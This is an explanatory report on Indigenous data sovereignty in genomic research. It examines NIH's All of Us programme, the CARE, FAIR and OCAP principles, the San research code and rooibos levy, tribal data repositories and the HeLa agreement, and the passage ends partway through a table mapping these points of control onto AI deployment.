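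The All of Us Research Program's *Working with All of Us data* gives two reasons why NIH refused wider tribal consent: some tribes have no IRB, and the programme lacks the resources to track each participant's tribe. The first reason is weak because a tribe does not need an IRB to give approval. The second is stronger because, although the enrolment survey has a question about tribe, answering it is optional, nobody checks the answers, and some people who identify as Native do not belong to any tribe.

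The refusal to ask participants to opt in is harder to defend. USET SPF reports that NIH thought asking would burden participants too much. But one more question is a small burden compared with having researchers use your genome because you missed an email. An opt-in would have left out some willing people who never replied, which is a loss to research. It also would not have given tribes a say, since each person would still have decided alone.

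NIH made one concession before working out the details. After tribal leaders raised religious concerns about how samples were disposed of, the programme let Native participants who withdrew request an "intertribal blessing ceremony". It then asked tribes in 2023 how to hold one. USET SPF replied that ceremonies differ between tribes and that NIH could not standardise them. The programme said it would look into ceremonies specific to a participant's tribe or culture.

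### Who checks the research now?

Researchers in the All of Us Research Program do not need a tribe's approval to use Native participants' data. The programme's policy, *Respectful Research Involving American Indian and Alaska Native (AI/AN) Populations* (2025), forbids them to try to identify a participant's tribe or home region, or to use the data to settle tribal enrolment. The programme may audit projects on Native populations more often and may report violations to NIH's Tribal Advisory Committee.

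The Resource Access Board enforces these rules. It can lock a project or suspend a researcher's access, which is more than most community advisory boards can do. It reviews flagged projects and a random selection of others, but it does not approve every study on Native people in advance. Anyone can flag a project from the public list. In 2019, the National Indian Health Board objected to this kind of arrangement, saying that tribes should not have to monitor the scientific community's proposals. Such monitoring would now be a large task, since NIH (2026) counts nearly 23,000 researchers behind more than 1,400 papers. The programme's published policies do not describe a case in which the Resource Access Board stopped a harmful study of Native participants.

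Hiding tribal affiliation makes it harder to stigmatise a particular tribe, but a paper can still make a damaging claim about American Indians in general. The programme warns researchers not to generalise. In early comparisons, its Native participants differed substantially from people in data volunteered by tribes on tribal land, including in income and access to health care. A careless author could therefore attribute a result to tribes that are barely represented in the data.

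As of 2026, All of Us still does not recruit on tribal land and, according to its guidance, has not partnered with any tribe. Its June 2026 release covers more than 747,000 people.

### The cost of asking late

By the time formal consultation began, NIH had obligations to two groups whose wishes could conflict. Native participants had volunteered their data, some hoping to help their communities, and tribal governments wanted authority over that data. The programme now justifies the release partly as a way to honour the participants' contributions. This argument is fair, but NIH created much of the conflict by enrolling people before it had settled the tribes' role.

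NIH could have consulted tribes earlier without giving any one of them a veto over the whole programme. It could have started with a few willing tribes, agreed terms with each, and told Native volunteers elsewhere, before they signed up, what role their tribe would have. This would have been slow, and some tribes would have refused. But NIH's approach was also slow, and researchers went without the data for nearly five years.

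Tribes could influence the terms of All of Us but not whether it existed. They still have some leverage, because the programme needs their permission to recruit on their land and to release tribal affiliations. That leverage depends on whether NIH wants those things enough to negotiate and has the staff to do it. Stanciuc (2026), in *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database*, reports that the June release came just as the programme's funding was being cut.

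## What do the CARE principles require, and who enforces them?

Tribes won their concessions from All of Us by bargaining with a single programme for years. The CARE principles are meant to set terms in advance for anyone who holds data about an Indigenous people. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous researchers and their allies, published them in 2019, but it cannot penalise anyone who ignores them. They become binding only when a funder, ethics committee, repository or journal makes them a condition of something researchers need, such as money or publication. Most institutions that mention CARE only recommend it, and there is very little evidence on whether researchers comply.

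### What CARE asks of a data holder

CARE stands for Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics. Each principle has three parts, and Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles* gives the wording of all twelve. For example, suppose a university holds the results of a diabetes survey of one tribe.

| Part | What it asks | What the university might do |
|---|---|---|
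| C1. Development and innovation | Help Indigenous nations use and reuse data | Give the tribe's health department a working copy and help with analysis |
| C2. Governance and engagement | Make data useful for planning and judging services | Break the results down by clinic |
| C3. Equitable outcomes | Share the value that data create | Agree on a share of royalties from any new test |
| A1. Rights and interests | Respect collective as well as individual consent | Ask the tribe's government as well as each participant |
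| A2. Data for governance | Make data available to Indigenous nations | Let the tribe see its own data without applying like an outsider |
| A3. Governance of data | Let the people set the rules and lead decisions on access | Send outside requests to the tribe's review board |
| R1. Relationships | Build respect and trust on the people's terms | Keep meeting the tribe after the grant ends |
| R2. Capability | Develop data skills, jobs and infrastructure | Train and pay tribal members as analysts |
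| R3. Languages and worldviews | Fund data grounded in Indigenous languages and values | Pay for a questionnaire in the tribe's language |
| E1. Harm and benefit | Avoid stigma, and let the people concerned judge harm | Ask tribal reviewers to read a draft on obesity |
| E2. Justice | Address imbalances of power | Give the tribe seats on the committee that manages the data |
| E3. Future use | Plan for later uses and record any limits | State in the file's description that reuse needs new consent |

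Of the CARE principles, Authority to Control would most clearly move decisions from the university to the tribe. Under much of the rest, the university keeps its authority but is expected to use it more considerately. A1 also goes further than the Common Rule, under which only individuals consent. But CARE doesn't settle what to do when collective and individual wishes conflict, as when a Navajo patient wants to join a genetic study that the Navajo Nation forbids.

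The CARE principles cover data on Indigenous lands, resources and knowledge as well as health records, so they can apply to a soil database or a plant collection.

### Why FAIR was not enough

The CARE principles are a companion to the FAIR principles, which a group of scientists published in 2016 because research data so often become lost or unreadable after a project ends. Under FAIR, data should be findable, with a permanent identifier and a good description. They should be accessible, so that a user can retrieve them or learn the conditions for doing so. They should also be interoperable, in standard formats that other software can combine, and reusable, with enough information about their origin and licence for others to use them.

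*Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dataset can be FAIR while access is restricted, as long as the conditions are clear. FAIR does not specify who sets those conditions. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that FAIR concentrates on features that make sharing easier and ignores differences in power and history. If Arizona State University had catalogued the Havasupai blood samples with standard codes and a clear procedure for requests, more laboratories could have used them, but the tribe would have had no more say in how they were used.

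The Alliance describes CARE and FAIR as complementary, and in one respect CARE depends on FAIR. A university can't ask a Māori community about reusing a dataset it doesn't know it has. Brown and colleagues write that New Zealand's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, and so do not know what they have or how much.

### OCAP and possession

OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) is older and more direct than CARE. First Nations in Canada developed it in the 1990s, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre owns the trademark. Ownership means that a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from the design to the use of the results. Access means that the community can get information about itself no matter who holds it. Possession means physical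 custody of the data.

CARE does not require that Indigenous peoples have possession of their data. Under A3, they should be "active leaders in the stewardship of, and access to" the data, but a university could meet that wording while keeping the only copy on its own server. If the university later changed its mind about sharing control, the community would have to argue with it, whereas a First Nation that holds the data can decline a request itself.

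Leaving out a rule that every people must hold its own data probably made CARE easier to adopt worldwide, because many peoples lack the money and trained staff to run a secure data centre. It also made CARE easier for universities to accept.

### A minimum standard

In 2025 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance tried to correct the misuse of CARE as a replacement for the rules of particular peoples. Its short communiqué, *CARE Directs Us Home*, describes CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, including old collections. Data holders should put a people's own rules first where they exist. A people without such rules can use CARE as a framework for telling outsiders what it expects.

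The argument for local rules is that they make a university accountable to a specific government. A university that agrees to follow the Karuk Tribe's policy on research partnerships must answer to the Tribe, while a general promise to respect Indigenous peoples leaves it answerable to no one in particular. Local rules can also settle details that no global document could, such as how long a nation has to respond to a manuscript, which is 45 days for the Chickasaw Nation.

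However, many peoples have no written rules to put first. The communiqué lists local codes from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the Sámi homeland and elsewhere, but for the United States it names only two tribes' documents, one of them still forthcoming. The list is far from complete and omits the Navajo and Chickasaw codes. Even so, a researcher who looks for local rules, as CARE directs, will often find none, and only the minimum will apply.

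### Funders: permission to withhold data

NIH has strong leverage over the researchers it funds. NIH (2020) announced a policy, effective January 2023, that requires applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. NIH staff assess the plan and monitor compliance. NIH expects researchers to share as much as is appropriate, but accepts legal, ethical and technical reasons for withholding data. It also promises to respect tribal sovereignty even when a tribe has no written research law. This goes further than the Common Rule provisions that depend on a law the tribe has passed.

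Two years later NIH (2022) explained that researchers can limit sharing because of a tribe's laws, policies, preferences or spiritual values, even when the data contain no names and federal privacy rules do not protect them. In response to comments that tribal law might not permit broad sharing, NIH (2014) had already clarified that researchers could request exceptions to its rule on depositing genomic data. When researchers do deposit such data, NIH has their institution certify that the submission is consistent with tribal law and an IRB certify that it considered risks to groups.

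The 2022 NIH notice mentions CARE once in its main text, as something some tribes may prefer. It offers best practices rather than requirements for research within tribal jurisdiction. Commenters asked NIH to include urban communities, state-recognised tribes and Native Hawaiians. NIH replied that researchers working with these groups might find the advice useful.

These rules work much better when the researcher wants to honour a tribe's refusal, because the researcher writes the plan and NIH asks for a tribe's letter or resolution only "when required and if possible". If the researcher leaves out the tribe's conditions, NIH staff have to notice the omission themselves. If the conditions are in an approved plan, the researcher must follow them, and NIH could treat a breach like any other broken condition of a grant, though the tribe would still have to persuade NIH to act.

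NIH is stricter with its own scientists. In July 2025, NIH (2025) barred its IRB from approving a study that needs a tribe's approval until the tribe approves it. The scientist must first consult NIH's Tribal Health Research Office, which advises whether to involve a tribe and which one. The rule covers new research on any data or samples originally collected within tribal jurisdiction, even if the scientist cannot tell whose they are. Under the 2008 federal guidance, research on such unidentifiable data or samples could go ahead without any review. When feasible, most members of the board that reviews these studies must be Native.

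A tribe's power under this rule is greatest at the start of a study. If the tribe later withdraws its approval, the scientist must tell the IRB, which decides whether to suspend the study. The rule also covers only NIH's in-house research, so it doesn't apply to a university geneticist with an NIH grant.

NIH made the same distinction for stored samples. In September 2025, it announced that tribes may ask it to return samples it holds, or to dispose of them in a culturally appropriate way, if funding is available (NIH, 2025). It only encourages other researchers to adopt these options where practical. A tribe in the position of the Havasupai, whose blood samples were held by a university, would still have to negotiate or sue.

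In September 2024, NIH was developing a broader policy on Indigenous data sovereignty, according to the National Indian Health Board's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Meeting and NIH TAC Meeting*. The board hoped the policy would give tribal leaders more power over proposed university studies. In August 2025, NIH's *Considerations for Researchers Working with AI/AN Communities* still referred researchers to the 2022 notice and its best practices.

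NIH's monitoring of compliance has been weak even on security, which it cares about more than tribes' conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NIH start proactively checking whether researchers follow its security rules for human genomic data. If NIH was not systematically checking security, it probably did not know how often researchers ignored a tribe's conditions. NIH (2025) cited the GAO's recommendation in December when it proposed tighter controls on access. Under the draft, a repository would have to review each request for genomic data before granting it, and researchers would consider group harm when deciding whether other data need the same protection.

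### National codes and ethics committees

Some countries write Indigenous control into their research codes. Garrison and Carroll give the example of Australia, where the national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies issued a code of ethics in 2020. The code reflects standards such as CARE and supports communities' right to control research. Ethics committees normally check a study before it begins, and Australian universities investigate their own staff for alleged breaches of research codes. A community with a complaint therefore depends a good deal on the researcher's employer. Garrison and Carroll cite no figures on how often the code has stopped or changed a study.

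Ordinary data protection law is a poor substitute for the CARE principles. *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* (Siri, Storm Mienna and Axelsson, 2026) argues that the European Union's data protection regulation offers only limited safeguards for collective rights. The Common Rule has the same weakness. The paper also warns that open science under FAIR may violate the right of peoples such as the Sámi to govern their own data.

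A 2023 report by Sterling and colleagues, cited by Brown and colleagues, found that in New Zealand, research data about or connected to Māori frequently fail to meet the CARE principles or Māori data frameworks. The finding as cited does not include a rate, and universities that cannot list the Māori data they hold would struggle to calculate one.

### Labels that travel with the data

A restriction doesn't work if the person downloading a file doesn't know about it. Lydia Jennings, a soil scientist and citizen of the Pascua Yaqui Tribe and Huichol, ran into this problem in soil databases and plant collections. According to the Udall Center's *New Guidelines Created for Publishing Indigenous Data*, a record might describe a sample as culturally significant to Native Americans without naming the nation, and credit only the researchers who collected it.

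Local Contexts, an organisation that works on Indigenous rights in data and collections, supplies digital tags called Labels and Notices. Communities write Labels to explain where material comes from and how others may use it. Researchers and institutions can attach Notices to flag an Indigenous interest before a community has written a Label. The Indigenous Land and Data Stewards Lab's *Recently published guidance on implementing the CARE Principles* explains that a Label stays with the data through every stage, including later reuse. It adds that repositories are usually funded to preserve data, not to plan studies, so with older data a community may become involved only at the preservation stage.

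Communities use Labels to tell users how they want their data used, but someone who reads that they should ask permission can still download the data without asking, unless the repository connects the Label to a review of requests. Whether anything happens after a breach then depends on the repository's staff. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often users follow Labels.

Naming a people in shared data can also expose them to group harm. To reduce this risk, NIH suggests that researchers consider removing tribal affiliation from shared data, as All of Us does. Under CARE's E3, however, data holders should record where data came from. A repository that doesn't know which tribe the data came from can't ask for its permission. The repository could keep the name in a restricted record that its staff use to forward requests and that outside researchers never see. This would address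 both concerns, but it would require trusting the staff.

### Journals

Academics need to publish, so an editor's demand for data is hard to refuse. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), which publishes earth and space science journals, requires authors to make their data available for peer review and deposit them in a repository by publication. A promise to supply data on request is not enough, and AGU generally will not publish a paper without available data. For data involving Indigenous peoples, authors "should be aware of" CARE and should discuss any exception with the editor.

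So the editor decides whether a tribe's refusal is a good enough reason to withhold data. The incentives also favor depositing data. An author who withholds it without an exception risks rejection, but AGU's data instructions set no penalty for depositing a tribe's data without asking.

Garrison and Carroll relay complaints that journal editors have asked researchers for data that a tribe wanted withheld. They mention these complaints in the background to their study, not in the interviews, and do not name the journals, count the cases or explain how the disputes ended. They attribute the problem to researchers, institutions and editors who don't clearly understand that NIH allows exceptions. A 2022 White House memo may have added to the confusion, because it told agencies to make the data behind federally funded papers openly accessible and appeared to leave no room for tribal limits.

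Other researchers have published their findings but restricted access to their data. *Not All Stress Is the Same*, a 2026 paper on stress hormones from a research group at the University of Zurich, cites CARE as the reason. Anyone who wants the data must explain how they will use and secure it, how the communities are likely to benefit, and how they will avoid stigmatising interpretations. The request also needs ethics approval and a review by an advisory council from the Tsimane, an Indigenous people in Bolivia. The same group's *Oxytocin varies across the life course in a sex-specific way* (2025) restricts its data for the same reason but makes the analysis code public, so readers can at least inspect the method.

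In these papers, CARE helped to justify an exception to open data. They are weaker evidence of community control, because requests go to two researchers at the university and the council can review only the ones that reach it.

In 2026 Jennings and her colleagues published guidelines for journals. *Data Ownership & Indigenous Sovereignty*, from NISO, a standards body that supported the project, cites inconsistent application of CARE as part of the background to the guidelines. The Udall Center reports that the project held four workshops between 2023 and 2025 and that more than 125 scholars, publishers, editors and metadata experts contributed. The guidelines recommend that journals include Indigenous community members or organisations as reviewers and credit them properly. They also recommend titles and abstracts in Indigenous languages, help with publishing fees for Indigenous authors,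 and free access to the papers.

Most of these changes would give communities recognition and let them read what researchers write about them. Community reviewers would have more influence, although an editor can overrule a reviewer. *Announcing the Guidelines for Indigenous Data Governance in Scholarly Publishing* (Giampoala, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) invites authors, editors and publishers to adopt the guidelines, so compliance is voluntary. AGU helped to organise the project and links to the guidelines from its advice to authors, but under its own data rules the editor still decides on exceptions. The guidelines are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

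### Citing CARE without giving up authority

One objection to CARE is that an institution can endorse it and keep all its decision-making power. For example, Imperial College London tells staff and students who handle Indigenous data to be aware of the principles and follow them. Its page does not identify anyone who checks compliance, a point at which an Indigenous people could refuse, or a consequence for ignoring the advice. The page is only an introduction, though, and the university's ethics committees may do more.

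Critics can cite CARE's own text, which says under Responsibility that those who work with Indigenous data must provide "meaningful and openly available evidence" of their efforts and of the benefits to Indigenous peoples. A university could begin by publishing how many requests for Indigenous data it received, who decided them and how many they refused. A journal could do the same for exceptions to its data rules. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether an institution has given up some authority or only added a statement to its website.

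The academic literature doesn't fill the gap. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* (2025) found that 23 of its included articles, more than half, set out a theoretical framework or guidelines. Some people both write the principles and report on them. Stephanie Russo Carroll, for example, co-led the drafting of CARE and helped write the 2025 communiqué and lead the journal guidelines. She knows the subject as well as anyone, but independent researchers would be better placed to judge whether CARE has worked.

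There is still a good case for common principles. A scientist combining soil or genome data from forty peoples cannot work out from scratch with each of them which conditions are reasonable. Peoples without a research code need something to cite, and so does a researcher who supports tribal data ownership but faces an editor who has never heard of it. If a journal dropped CARE from its rules, it would probably just require researchers to share their data, since few editors would think to look for the tribe's own code.

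The charge is right about the limits of CARE alone, but it would be wrong to conclude that peoples would be better off without it. Researchers willing to withhold data can cite CARE as a respectable reason, but unwilling ones need a rule that names who decides. NIH has such a rule for its own scientists. It requires the tribe's written approval where the tribe demands it, and forbids the IRB to go ahead without it. A journal could add a similar one-sentence rule asking authors who use a tribe's data for a letter from whoever the tribe has authorised to approve the data's release.

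## Can communities gain control by holding the data or writing the contract?

A community that cannot make laws for researchers can still refuse to work with them, keep the samples and data itself, or require a signed contract. Refusal alone has been weak because geneticists need so few volunteers. Keeping the samples and data gives a community more control, since whoever runs the freezer or server can turn down a request without persuading anyone else to act. But this costs money and gives no control over copies already held elsewhere.

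### The San and the geneticists

The San, the hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa, have been studied by researchers for centuries. In 2010 an international team published genome sequences from four San men in Namibia. San leaders found some of the conclusions private and pejorative, and they asked how the men had given consent. The researchers refused to explain and replied that ethics committees had fully approved the project. Those committees had no duty to answer to the San, so the San had no one to appeal to.

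According to Akst's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*, that study was the main impetus for the San Code of Research Ethics. Leaders of three South African San groups, representing about 8,000 people, issued the code in March 2017. San organisations already had a contract for researchers and film-makers, drafted in 1998, but in it visitors mainly described projects they had already planned. Under the code, San people help design the research from the first idea, and researchers must follow a process with the South African San Council through to publication. *The San Code of Research Ethics*, by Chennells and Schroeder, reprints the code in full.

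The code is not law, so no court can fine a researcher for ignoring it. In it, the San say they will try to use dispute resolution, might in extreme cases publish the names of unethical researchers in a "black book", and can refuse to work with an offender's whole institution. The last threat is the strongest because a geneticist who ignores the code could make a colleague in linguistics lose years of fieldwork, which gives the colleague a reason to object.

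A boycott only works if people keep to it, though, and the 2010 team needed only four men. At the workshops where they drafted the code, San delegates worried about "free riders" who would join a study for cash whatever the community thought.

The code also covers only a small part of the San. TRUST's *Africa*, a page from the European research project that supported the drafting, explains that the San Council cannot approve work outside South Africa. About 11,000 of some 111,000 San live there, according to estimates given by Chennells and Schroeder. The four men in the study that prompted the code lived in Namibia, so the Council could not have approved or refused that study.

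There is little evidence of what the code has changed. According to one testimonial on TRUST's page, the San give permission only if they have seen what a researcher proposes and are satisfied with it, but the testimonial does not mention a study that they turned down. By 2019 San leaders were still asking why some researchers came in "through the window", their phrase for avoiding the Council, and how to pay for an online approval system. For *The San Code of Ethics Versus International Ethical Guidelines*, Akpa-Inyang (2025) interviewed 12 biomedical researchers in South Africa, who saw important similarities between the code and the main international guidelines. These similarities make the code easier for an ethics committee to accept, but they are not evidence that anyone follows it. Akpa-Inyang did not interview San people.

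The San code's best chance of enforcement may be through funders. The European Commission made a related document, the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, a mandatory reference for its research programmes. Scientists who want Commission funding therefore have to consider similar values, but the Commission, not the San Council, awards the grants.

### Why the San did better with tea

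The same council got much further with rooibos, a South African shrub that companies sell as tea. South Africa's Biodiversity Act of 2004 requires a permit for commercial development of indigenous plants. A company whose product draws on traditional knowledge must first agree to share the benefits with the people who hold that knowledge. The San Council made its claim in 2010. The industry disputed it, but a government-commissioned study found no good reason to reject it, and the government told the two sides to negotiate.

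They reached an agreement in 2019. Processors pay a levy of 1.5 percent of the farm-gate price, which is what farmers receive for the tea, and the San share it equally with the Khoi, a neighbouring people. The first payout, in 2022, was R12.2 million, or a little over $700,000. The money goes to community trusts, which can spend it on something larger than individuals could buy with their shares. If the San had divided their half among the 11,000 San in South Africa, each would have received about R550. The levy doesn't apply to the mark-up that foreign brands add, which is the source of much of the profit.

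TRUST calls this the biggest agreement between an industry and holders of traditional knowledge since the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and notes that the San Code's values feature prominently in it. The values were the same in both disputes, but only the tea companies risked losing a permit.

In an earlier deal, made in 2003, the San were promised a share of the income from a future slimming product based on Hoodia, a plant that San hunters chewed to suppress hunger. The companies developing it gave up, and the San received very little. Rooibos was already on sale, so the levy did not depend on anyone developing a new product.

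The Biodiversity Act requires a company selling rooibos to negotiate with the San. It excludes human genetic material, so a geneticist studying San DNA would not have to negotiate under the act, even if the research led to a drug.

### A repository on tribal land

The Native BioData Consortium in South Dakota tries to keep samples and data where outsiders have to ask for them. Indigenous scientists founded the non-profit in 2018 in Eagle Butte, on the Cheyenne River Sioux Reservation. Its *About Us* page traces it to two Stanford University projects that began in 2015, one of them on autoimmune disease among the Lakota.

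The consortium works under the jurisdiction of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe but is not part of a tribal government. It has its own managers, an Indigenous board of directors and a tribal community advisory board. Krystal Tsosie, a co-founder, writes in *Considerations for Community Engagement in Genomics for Indigenous Peoples* that the IRB of Sitting Bull College, a tribal college, oversees the consortium's research. She distinguishes tribes that handle all their own data from tribes that keep full ownership but have a trusted Native organisation handle it for them. The consortium offers this service, which suits a tribe that has a research code but no laboratory.

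The consortium stores DNA samples and data for individual tribes in its own facility. It also hosts the newer Tribal Data Repository, which NIH agreed to fund in December 2023. The repository's team planned to start with survey answers from federal COVID-19 studies, such as a person's age, education and vaccinations, and later adapt the system for genetic data, which carry more risk.

Hult reports in *South Dakota tribes seek restoration of federal support* that the team built linked servers in Eagle Butte and Wisconsin to keep the data out of the cloud. The Wisconsin server is presumably with the project's partners at the state university. The second site protects the data against fire or a failed disk, but it puts part of the system outside the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe's jurisdiction.

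### How the repository would decide a request

A scientist who wants data would start at an online interface that shows which contracts the relevant tribes require. The team wrote 82 contract templates and related documents for tribes to use. Outside advisory committees of tribal experts, including voting panels, review and approve requests, according to ASU News' *Professor creates 'a safe harbor' for Indigenous data* (2025). At a typical federal repository, by contrast, the people deciding requests usually have no expertise in managing Native data, as *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* notes.

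In a newspaper article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Joseph Yracheta, the consortium's director, explains that the contract would require users to follow the laws of each tribal nation. The contract matters because American courts generally deny tribes authority over people who are not members, but make an exception for outsiders who enter contracts or other consensual dealings with a tribe. The exception is strongest for what people do on the reservation. A tribe might still have to go to a non-tribal court to enforce a contract against a scientist who misused data in Boston, but it could show the judge a signed promise, which is clearer than anything the Havasupai had.

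After approval, the scientist would work inside a virtual container, a closed computing environment containing the data and analysis software. *Indigenous Peoples Leading Science and Controlling Repositories* (Yracheta, 2026) lists this container among tools that would let a repository revoke access immediately. Yracheta's slides also describe a consent portal where participants and tribal authorities could see who was using the data, when permission expires, and what the researchers had written, including draft manuscripts. The Navajo board gets much of this information from quarterly reports. A portal could supply it continuously, and repository staff could cut off a user who broke the terms.

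It is not entirely clear whether a tribe or a panel would prevail if they disagreed. ASU News describes panels approving requests, while Yracheta's slides give ultimate authority to tribal nations. Probably a panel judges the proposal and a tribe can still keep its own data out. The system is also federated, so a tribe can hold its data on its own server and connect that server to the others. This partly meets the wishes of one of Garrison and Carroll's interviewees, who wanted researchers to return data to the community instead of sending them to a central repository.

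### Who pays for the servers?

The NIH award was $9 million. Native BioData Consortium's *NIH awards $9 million for Indigenous Tribal Data Repository* (2023) names Stanford as the prime awardee and administrator and the consortium as project leader. Hult reports that Stanford received $2 million for administration and that several teams divided the other $7 million, with about $3 million going to the consortium.

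The team argued with NIH before and after the award over who would own the data and set the terms of access. Within months of announcing the award, NIH shortened the project by a year. In March 2025 it cut the project's funding along with that of other COVID-19 research, when the consortium had spent only about a third of its share. (Yracheta dates the official notice to July.) Five Sioux tribes wrote to their congressman asking for the funding to be restored. "We took the money and built the box," Yracheta told Hult, but the team had not yet started persuading tribes to put data in it.

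More than a year later the consortium was still explaining the project to possible users. The Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance's *Webinar* (2026) advertised a September session in which its directors would discuss the contracts, the security problems and what they regard as NIH's inherent bias. The repository has therefore had little chance to apply its careful rules, and no panel is known to have refused a scientist.

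The consortium still gained something from custody. When a federal agency cancels a grant for a database it runs itself, it decides what happens to the contents. Here NIH could stop paying, but the servers stayed in Eagle Butte. If tribes had already deposited their data, the loss of funding would have been a serious problem, but NIH would not have had the only copy.

Tsosie reports a survey of tribal community members that bears on whether tribes will take part. In it, 70 percent said they would be more willing to join a study led or partnered by a charity, non-profit or patient group, compared with 53 percent for a federal institution other than the Indian Health Service and 37 percent for a drug company. People who say they would trust a non-profit may not trust this one, and Tsosie has an interest in the answer. Still, the result suggests that people's willingness to share their data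 depends on who holds them.

### When the university keeps the freezer

Scientists collected blood from Aboriginal communities in Australia from the 1960s onwards, and the Australian National University (ANU) ended up with about 7,000 samples. Many came from people whose consent would not meet modern standards. In 2013 ANU set up the National Centre for Indigenous Genomics to decide what to do with the samples.

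The university kept the blood samples but gave responsibility for the collection to a board with an Indigenous majority, under a university statute. The centre's staff visit the communities, look for donors or their families, and ask what they want done with the blood. Outside researchers have to apply for access.

This has produced actual decisions. The centre returned blood from people who had died to Galiwin'ku, a community in Arnhem Land in northern Australia, for burial. Other people agreed to take part in new research, and in 2023 scientists published an analysis of 159 genomes from four communities. The custodian consulted the community at Galiwin'ku, whereas the Havasupai got their relatives' blood back after years in court.

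The Australian board has more control than an advisory group because it makes decisions about the collection, but the Australian National University (ANU) made the board's statute and can change it. No university can remove the Native BioData Consortium's board, but the consortium has to raise the money to operate. ANU already had freezers, staff and a salary budget, which probably explains why its centre has a longer record of decisions.

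A contract can also give a community control over data that someone else holds. In Ontario, the research institute ICES holds administrative health data for the province. *Indigenous Peoples' Data During COVID-19* describes ICES's agreement with the Chiefs of Ontario, which coordinates 133 First Nations. Under the agreement, which follows the OCAP principles, ICES analyses health data at the First Nations' request. The agreement was in place before the pandemic, so the First Nations did not have to negotiate one during it. They do not have physical possession of the data, which is the fourth OCAP principle, and they depend on ICES to honour the agreement. In return, they can use data and analysts that few of them could afford alone.

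### The Lacks family and the HeLa genome

Henrietta Lacks was a Black woman who died of cervical cancer in Baltimore in 1951. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital had taken cells from her tumour without asking her, and laboratories around the world still grow them under the name HeLa. In March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Germany published the cells' genome online. Nobody had asked her descendants, who share part of that genome. After they objected, the team took the data down.

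The Lacks family had no tribe, research code or contract to support it, and US law did not require its consent. It did have public sympathy, partly because of a best-selling book about Lacks. NIH was also funding another HeLa genome study that was about to be published. NIH's director, Francis Collins, met the family and discussed whether to release the data openly, restrict access or withhold them. In August 2013 they agreed on restricted access.

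Under the agreement, a researcher applies to an NIH database and promises to use the genome only for biomedical research, not to contact the family, and to disclose any commercial plans. Two members of the Lacks family sit and vote on a working group that checks whether the proposal fits these terms. The group reports to the NIH director's advisory committee, which makes a recommendation, and the director makes the final decision.

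The family members on the committee would struggle to stop a study that NIH's director wanted, though a director would be reluctant to overrule them in public, since the arrangement exists to repair relations with the family. The family's clearest effect came before the committee existed, when its objection turned an open dataset into a restricted one. Its seats on the committee help keep the data restricted and let the family see what researchers propose.

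Another gap in the agreement is that NIH expects researchers it funds to put new HeLa genome data in the restricted database but can only encourage others to do so. A privately funded laboratory with a vial of the cells could sequence them again and post the data online.

### An urban centre that already had the data

The Tucson Indian Center in Arizona has held its own data for decades but gained little control from it. The center, which is not a tribal government, has served Native people in the city since 1963 with medical care, job training and emergency housing. Baysa, Lopez and Fred write in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (2026) that for years nearly all the data it collected, including its intake forms, satisfaction surveys and reporting metrics, were "designed to answer someone else's questions".

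An organisation in this position can start by changing the forms. ASU News describes a small tribe in North Dakota that needed more ambulances but had no local statistics to support a grant application. The people who design a survey decide whether it collects such figures, and a community can't get them later by controlling access to the data. The Tucson centre is now developing its own model of data governance, based on Indigenous values.

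This gives the centre authority over its own records, so it could refuse a researcher access to them, but it cannot stop a nearby hospital from enrolling the same people in a genetic study. The centre's programmes also depend on funders who expect reports, so it can probably add its own questions more freely than it can drop the funders' questions.

### Copies that have already left

A custodian can refuse access only to data it still holds. Tsosie points out that data spend most of their life being stored, shared and reused, long after the consent form is signed, so at any given time others already hold much of the data that communities care about.

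| Material | What happens to copies already released |
|---|---|
| The 2010 San genomes | The team published them, and the San Council has no means of recalling them |
| Knowledge of rooibos | It has been public for generations, but processors owe the levy anyway |
| Data in the Tribal Data Repository | The container is meant to prevent new copies; older files in other databases stay there |
| Blood at the Australian centre | The centre can return its samples, but earlier results remain in print |
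| The HeLa genome | People who downloaded it in March 2013 could keep it, and laboratories still have the cells |
| The Tucson centre's records | Reports already sent to funders stay in the funders' files |

Containers are the best technical answer so far, because a scientist who never receives a file cannot pass it on. But they must still release results for the research to be useful. If a tribe withdrew permission after a scientist had calculated the tribe's rate of schizophrenia, the repository could close the scientist's account, but the scientist would still know the rate. Only contract terms covering publication would help at that stage, which is why many tribal research agreements include them.

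Yracheta's slides, crediting Tsosie, also list watermarks, which let owners trace their data. A watermark could show which user leaked a file. The tribe would need someone with the time to look for leaks, and then a contract to enforce, a journal willing to reject the resulting paper, or an employer willing to discipline the scientist.

The rooibos levy avoids the problem because it applies when a company sells tea, regardless of how many people already know the plant's uses. Human genetics has no such levy, but the Lacks estate sought something similar in 2021, when it sued Thermo Fisher Scientific for unjustly profiting from the sale of products made with HeLa cells. The company settled in 2023 on undisclosed terms. By then the cells had been in circulation for more than seventy years, and no custodian could have recalled them.

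## Which points of control carry over from a genomic study to AI deployment?

AI deployment means using an AI system on or among real people, for example to read scans in a hospital or rank job applicants for an employer. Each point at which a community can act in a genomic study has a rough counterpart in AI deployment, but there someone other than the community usually makes the decision.

| Point in a genomic study | What a community can do there | Nearest counterpart in AI | Who usually decides |
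|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Refuse a permit or the use of a clinic | Procurement, when a hospital, school or agency chooses a system | The buyer |
| Consent | Require the tribe's agreement as well as the donor's | Data licensing, when a developer asks or pays for training data | Whoever holds the data, if the developer asks |
| Custody | Keep the samples and decide on requests | Access to data that stay on the holder's server | Whoever runs the server |
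| Secondary use | Require new permission for a new study | Model updates and new uses | The developer, within the buyer's contract |
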